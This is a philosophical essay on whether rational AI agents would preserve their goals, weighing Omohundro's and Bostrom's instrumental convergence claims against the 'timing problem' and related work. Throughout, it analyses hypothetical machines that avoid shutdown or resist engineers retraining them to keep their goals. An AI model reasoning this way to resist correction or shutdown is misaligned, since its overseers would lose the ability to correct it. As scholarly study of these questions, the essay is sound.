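In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published a list that includes both needs Fourie hopes to reduce, for resources and for self-preservation. As Chin summarizes it, an efficient goal-directed system will try to improve itself, gain resources, avoid shutdown and protect its goal from change, whatever that goal is. If the last item is right, such a system has a reason not to give up its goal, whereas the swimmer can get out of her difficulty by giving up the race.

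### Why almost any goal seems worth keeping

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, because it is more likely to pursue them in the future if it still has them. He does not extend the argument to subgoals, which any intelligent agent will revise as it learns more. A system that makes paperclips can switch from steel wire to brass when steel runs short, but it has a reason to stop a programmer from turning it into a system that bakes cakes.

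This argument belongs with two broader claims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so we cannot assume that a very intelligent machine would share our goals. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He considers keeping one's goals even more fundamental, in a sense, than survival. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy disappears, as long as the others keep pursuing the same goal.

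*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a paperclip maximizer that begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. For it, the better goal is the one that would lead to more paperclips, which will normally be the one it already has. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the same reasoning in terms of utility. If a system cares only about maximizing its utility function and can predict that a certain action will alter that function, it will never choose that action, even if it has a mechanism for doing so.

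Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent might change its own final goals. First, other agents may be able to see its goals, and may refuse to deal with it unless it cares about keeping its word. Second, other agents may have preferences about its goals, which it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate. Third, it may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion. Fourth, part of its utility function may use more storage than it is worth, if that part rarely affects what the agent does.

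The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also mentions agents that change their goals so that they always honour contracts. Similarly, a prisoner who wants only a short sentence may do better if he comes to care more about keeping promises than about his sentence, because his accomplice can then trust him. The paperclip maximizer might even switch its goal from paperclips to ecosystems if a more powerful AI captured it and ordered it to.

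In each of these cases, the agent's present goals, taken together, give it reason to make the change. So the exceptions limit the claim that agents preserve their goals, but are consistent with its assumption that an agent judges a change of goal by the goals it has beforehand.

### Marian and the button

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. Bostrom relies only on means-rationality. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he leaves open whether some final goals are irrational. He allows that Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future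 pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday may describe someone irrational who could still be excellent at getting what he wants.

According to Southan and colleagues, an agent is means-irrational only when it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. An agent can keep taking the means for as long as it has the goal, and it no longer needs them once it has abandoned the goal. They conclude that there is no time at which abandoning a goal makes an agent means-irrational, and they call this the timing problem.

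Suppose Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. She also has a "goal preserve" button, and she knows that unless she presses it on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She paints all day and does not press the button. On the second day she leaves the wall half blue. According to the paper, she was not irrational on either day, because on the first she had the goal and was painting, and on the second she had no goal that required painting.

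The paper claims only that an AI system that dropped its goal would not be making a mistake about means. It does not deny that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, or predict that AI systems will drop their goals. The claim still matters for Bostrom, because he wants to predict what a machine will do from the fact that it reasons well about means. If good reasoning permits a machine either to keep its goal or to drop it, that fact alone is not enough to predict which it will do.

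Bostrom could reply that he only needs the machine to have some reason to keep its goal and no reason to drop it. We would then expect it to keep the goal, whether or not dropping it would be a mistake. That is sensible to expect of a machine that responds to such reasons, but it is weaker than the claim that a perfectly rational maximizer would *never* alter its function.

### What Marian does on the first day

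The obvious objection is that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still has her goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it. Likewise, if the swimmer let registration close tonight while still intending to race tomorrow, she would already be incoherent before she missed the race.

Southan and colleagues discuss this as the "delay objection". They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality by ensuring now that it will later lack the means it needs. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Marian may set herself up to fail at painting the wall because painting it will no longer be her goal when she fails.

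This answer would also excuse people who are incoherent. Suppose a dying woman intends her niece to have her house, and knows that this will happen only if she signs a will today. She does not sign it, and after her death the house goes to her brother. By then she has no goals, so she too never fails at a goal she has at the time. Yet if she still intended her niece to have the house when she refused to sign, she was as incoherent as the swimmer. One could reply that the exception does not cover her, because she lacked a signature and not a goal, but the reason for the exception applies to her just as well.

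The critics seem to be right that failing to achieve a goal does not make someone means-irrational. People can fail through bad luck without being irrational, and an incoherent person may succeed by accident. Someone is means-irrational when they do not take a means they believe necessary, which can happen long before any failure.

### Dropping a goal and arranging to lose it

The usual definition of means-end incoherence supports the critics in only one version of Marian's case. Suppose the button stops working at midnight and it is now 11:55 p.m. If she still intends to finish the wall, and believes she will finish it only if she now intends to press the button, she is incoherent as long as she does not intend to press it. She was not incoherent at noon, because she could still leave the decision until the evening.

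But Marian might instead look at the half-painted wall at five to twelve and decide that she doesn't want it blue after all. She then no longer has the end, so she doesn't need the button. She may be fickle or have poor taste, but she is not means-end incoherent. Southan and colleagues are right about this Marian, even if she had no good reason for changing her mind.

The same distinction applies to machines. One system might stop pursuing paperclips this evening. Another might keep pursuing them but do nothing about the engineers who are going to retrain it tomorrow, although it believes that resisting them now is the only way to get its paperclips made. If we can attribute intentions to these systems, only the second is incoherent. But the wide-scope requirement does not specifically require it to resist the engineers, because it could also comply by giving up paperclips tonight.

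The authors might try to defend the first Marian by saying that she has already given up the wall when she knowingly leaves the button alone. But Finlay says this of anyone who knowingly refuses the means, and on his view nobody can violate means-rationality. The authors need such violations to be possible, since they say that making sure one will lack the means is normally a violation.

Another defence of goal preservation starts from how people give up their ends. A person who wants a blue wall can give up that end just by deciding against it. A program whose goal of making paperclips is written in a file has to edit the file, and until it does, it still runs on the old goal. If it judges all its actions by that goal, it will also judge the edit by it, and the edit leads to fewer paperclips. Goal preservation is therefore easier to defend for an agent that can change its goal only by modifying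 itself than for one that can reconsider.

An agent of the first kind keeps its goal for an instrumental reason. This program can edit the file, but it leaves the file alone because of what the edit would lead to. A defender of the timing problem would point out that we learn nothing about instrumental reasoning from an agent that keeps a goal because it cannot change it, but that objection does not apply to this program, which can.

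### Ten paperclips a day

Much of the disagreement is about how to evaluate future outcomes. Suppose an agent can make ten paperclips a day for two days. If it switches its goal to baking cakes after the first day, it will bake ten cakes on the second day and make no paperclips.

Let V₁ measure how well a day goes by the goal the agent has on the first day, and V₂ how well it goes by whatever goal the agent has on the second. There are two ways of adding up the days:

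By the present goal: V₁(day one) + V₁(day two)

By each day's own goal: V₁(day one) + V₂(day two)

If the agent keeps its goal, it scores 10 + 10 = 20 by either method. If it switches, it scores 10 + 0 = 10 by its present goal, since cakes are not paperclips. By each day's own goal, it scores 10 + 10 = 20 if a cake counts for as much as a paperclip, so it loses nothing by switching. An agent that looked only one day ahead would see no difference between keeping its goal and switching by either method, because it makes ten paperclips on the first day whatever it does afterwards.

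In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter expressed Omohundro's argument mathematically and looked for situations where it fails. They distinguished three kinds of agent, which would treat the switch to cakes as follows.

| Agent | Goal by which it judges day two | What it expects to make on day two if it switches | Score for keeping | Score for switching |
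|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal it will have then | 10 cakes | 20 | 20 |
| Ignorant | its present goal | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Realistic | its present goal | 10 cakes | 20 | 10 |

The ignorant agent cares about paperclips on both days but overlooks that a new goal will change what it does, so it is indifferent to switching goals and may do so by accident. The realistic agent foresees this effect and judges it by its current goal, which it keeps unless a change would do no harm by that standard. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects and judges them by its current utility function.

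The hedonistic agent is indifferent between paperclips and cakes only because I chose equal numbers.

If each day is scored by the goal an agent has that day, a paperclip-making agent would prefer to switch, if it could, to a goal that gave the highest score to whatever happened. This scoring method therefore implies that an agent often *should* change to an easier goal, not just that it *may*.

Southan and colleagues do not want that result, and they need not accept it, because their argument is about whether an agent ever goes wrong, not about what would satisfy it most. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. She has failed the goal she had on Monday, but on their view she has not failed at any goal of her own, because by Tuesday she no longer had that one. She need not have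 gained anything by dropping the goal.

This treats means-rationality as a ban on a certain kind of failure, not as a quantity to maximize. Ronya could evaluate Tuesday by her present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if she will no longer have that goal by then. But whether it is irrelevant seems to depend on what the goal was. A thirsty man wants a drink only as long as he is thirsty, so he loses nothing by not drinking if his thirst disappears. A father wants his daughter to be safe whether or not he goes on caring about her, so he would see a pill that would make him indifferent to her as a threat to what he wants now.

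A goal like the thirsty man's gives an agent no reason to preserve it, but the realistic agent has a goal like the father's, which usually does give such a reason. The timing problem therefore shows that an agent can have a goal without having a reason to keep it, but it does not remove that reason for agents that care now about what happens later.

### How often random desires favour keeping them

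Bostrom's thesis concerns what agents with a wide range of goals are *likely* to do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests it by imagining an intelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Each possible outcome gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. We expect the same number for every outcome, our expectation is as likely to be too high as too low, and learning the number for one outcome gives us no information about another. Sia does whatever has the highest expected utility.

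In a single decision between two acts, such desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. A bias appears when Sia has further choices to make. Suppose she can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires, after which she will certainly choose *a*. She may also care about whether her desires change, so there are three outcomes to compare:

- keeping her desires and getting *a*;
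- keeping her desires and getting *b*;
- changing her desires and getting *a*.

She will change her desires only if she likes the third outcome more than both of the others. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If the three numbers also come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. With nine prizes instead of two, and a change that would still commit her to *a*, she would keep them nine times out of ten.

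The bias comes from the choices that Sia would lose by changing. It does not show that changing is a mistake, since in the remaining cases she rationally changes her desires. Gallow also describes a decision in which preserving her desire would be self-defeating. Sia wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible, but pressing it will make her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that one will restore her original desire. If she avoided the left-hand button to protect her desire, she would never satisfy it.

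Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, so he cannot say how often the bias would matter. He also warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he will not try to become one because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take. Likewise, a paperclip-making machine that would do better with a secure goal may still not secure it, because doing so would mean forgoing too many paperclips.

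Gallow's result does not answer the timing problem, because it assumes what Southan and colleagues dispute. Sia judges the outcome of a change by her present desires and predicts how her altered self will choose, which makes her much like Everitt's realistic agent.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Another objection concerns the step from a useful action to a reason for doing it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* starts from the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. For example, you have such a reason to put up your umbrella if you want to stay dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes or you would rather get wet.

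Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports his frightening conclusions. Sharadin mainly targets the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, not the claim about preserving goals, but he thinks the argument also applies to other dangerous behaviour.

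The objection is weaker in Marian's case. She will never finish the wall if she doesn't press the button and probably will finish it if she does, so pressing it promotes her goal on any account that gives weight to probability. Other agents may not be in her position. If nothing threatens a machine's goal, guarding it hardly makes success more likely, and the claim that "almost any agent has a reason to guard its goals" becomes much harder to defend.

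The common view about reasons does not settle the timing problem either. On that view, Marian has a reason to press the button on the first day, while she has the goal, and no reason to paint on the second day, when she has lost it. Southan and colleagues can accept both claims, since they deny only that ignoring the reason to press the button violates means-rationality.

Sharadin points out that philosophers had long used the same form of argument to reach more cheerful conclusions. John Rawls, for example, argued that people want certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life is. He had in mind people who can form, pursue and revise their goals. Someone who values the ability to revise her goals has a reason to protect that ability, and this reason may conflict with any reason she has to protect the goals themselves.

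*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a difficulty for the argument that machines will resist shutdown. Something that serves one of an agent's goals need not serve its goals as a whole. The same difficulty applies to the argument that machines will preserve their goals. Suppose a machine wants both to make paperclips and to obey its engineers, who tell it to stop caring about paperclips. Keeping the paperclip goal would help it make paperclips but would mean disobeying the engineers. We cannot predict what it will do just from the fact that it has goals, because that also depends on how much each one matters to it.

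### Ends-rationality and well-being

People do not usually guard their final goals as closely as the machines Bostrom describes would. He suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what those values are. Southan and colleagues name two other possible differences between people and machines.

The first is ends-rationality. If people choose their ends on the basis of reasons, they can discover that an end is not worth having and give it up. The paper takes no position on whether people are like this, but it assumes that a superintelligence would not be. It does so because defenders of instrumental convergence usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, and because it would be too easy to show that an agent that assesses its ends may change them. The timing problem is supposed to show that even an agent that cannot assess its ends can drop a goal without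 violating instrumental rationality.

The other difference is well-being. Imagine that the last human being on earth has the goal of having consistent values, but abandons it and adopts inconsistent ones. On the authors' view, she has not been instrumentally irrational. But if consistent values were good for her, she has made herself worse off, which is a different kind of mistake. An AI system without well-being could not make this mistake, so it would lack one reason people sometimes have for keeping their goals. If it did have well-being, that could give it reasons to keep some goals and abandon others.

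People often defend goal preservation with the example of Gandhi, who did not want to kill anyone and would have refused a pill that made him want to commit murder. Nearly everyone agrees that he would have been right to refuse, but this may be because murder is wrong, or because he thought it was. Neither reason can support Bostrom's thesis, which covers agents with any goals at all. One can set aside the appeal of Gandhi's goal by comparing an altruist, an egoist and a machine whose only final goal is to destroy buildings. It is much less obvious that the machine ought to refuse a pill that would remove that goal.

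The agent might still refuse the pill. If its goal is for there to be fewer buildings, and not just to destroy them for as long as it wants to, it will expect the pill to leave more of them standing. It can count that against the pill without having well-being or a view about whether destroying buildings is good.

Even if the timing problem is a sound objection, there may be other reasons to expect machines to preserve their goals. Engineers may build them to judge the future by their present goals, since systems that look ahead in this way are useful, or training may produce machines that resemble people in this respect. Southan and colleagues' argument is compatible with both possibilities. But these predictions are about particular ways of making machines and need evidence about those methods. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a prediction that would also cover a superintelligence unlike any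 system yet built.
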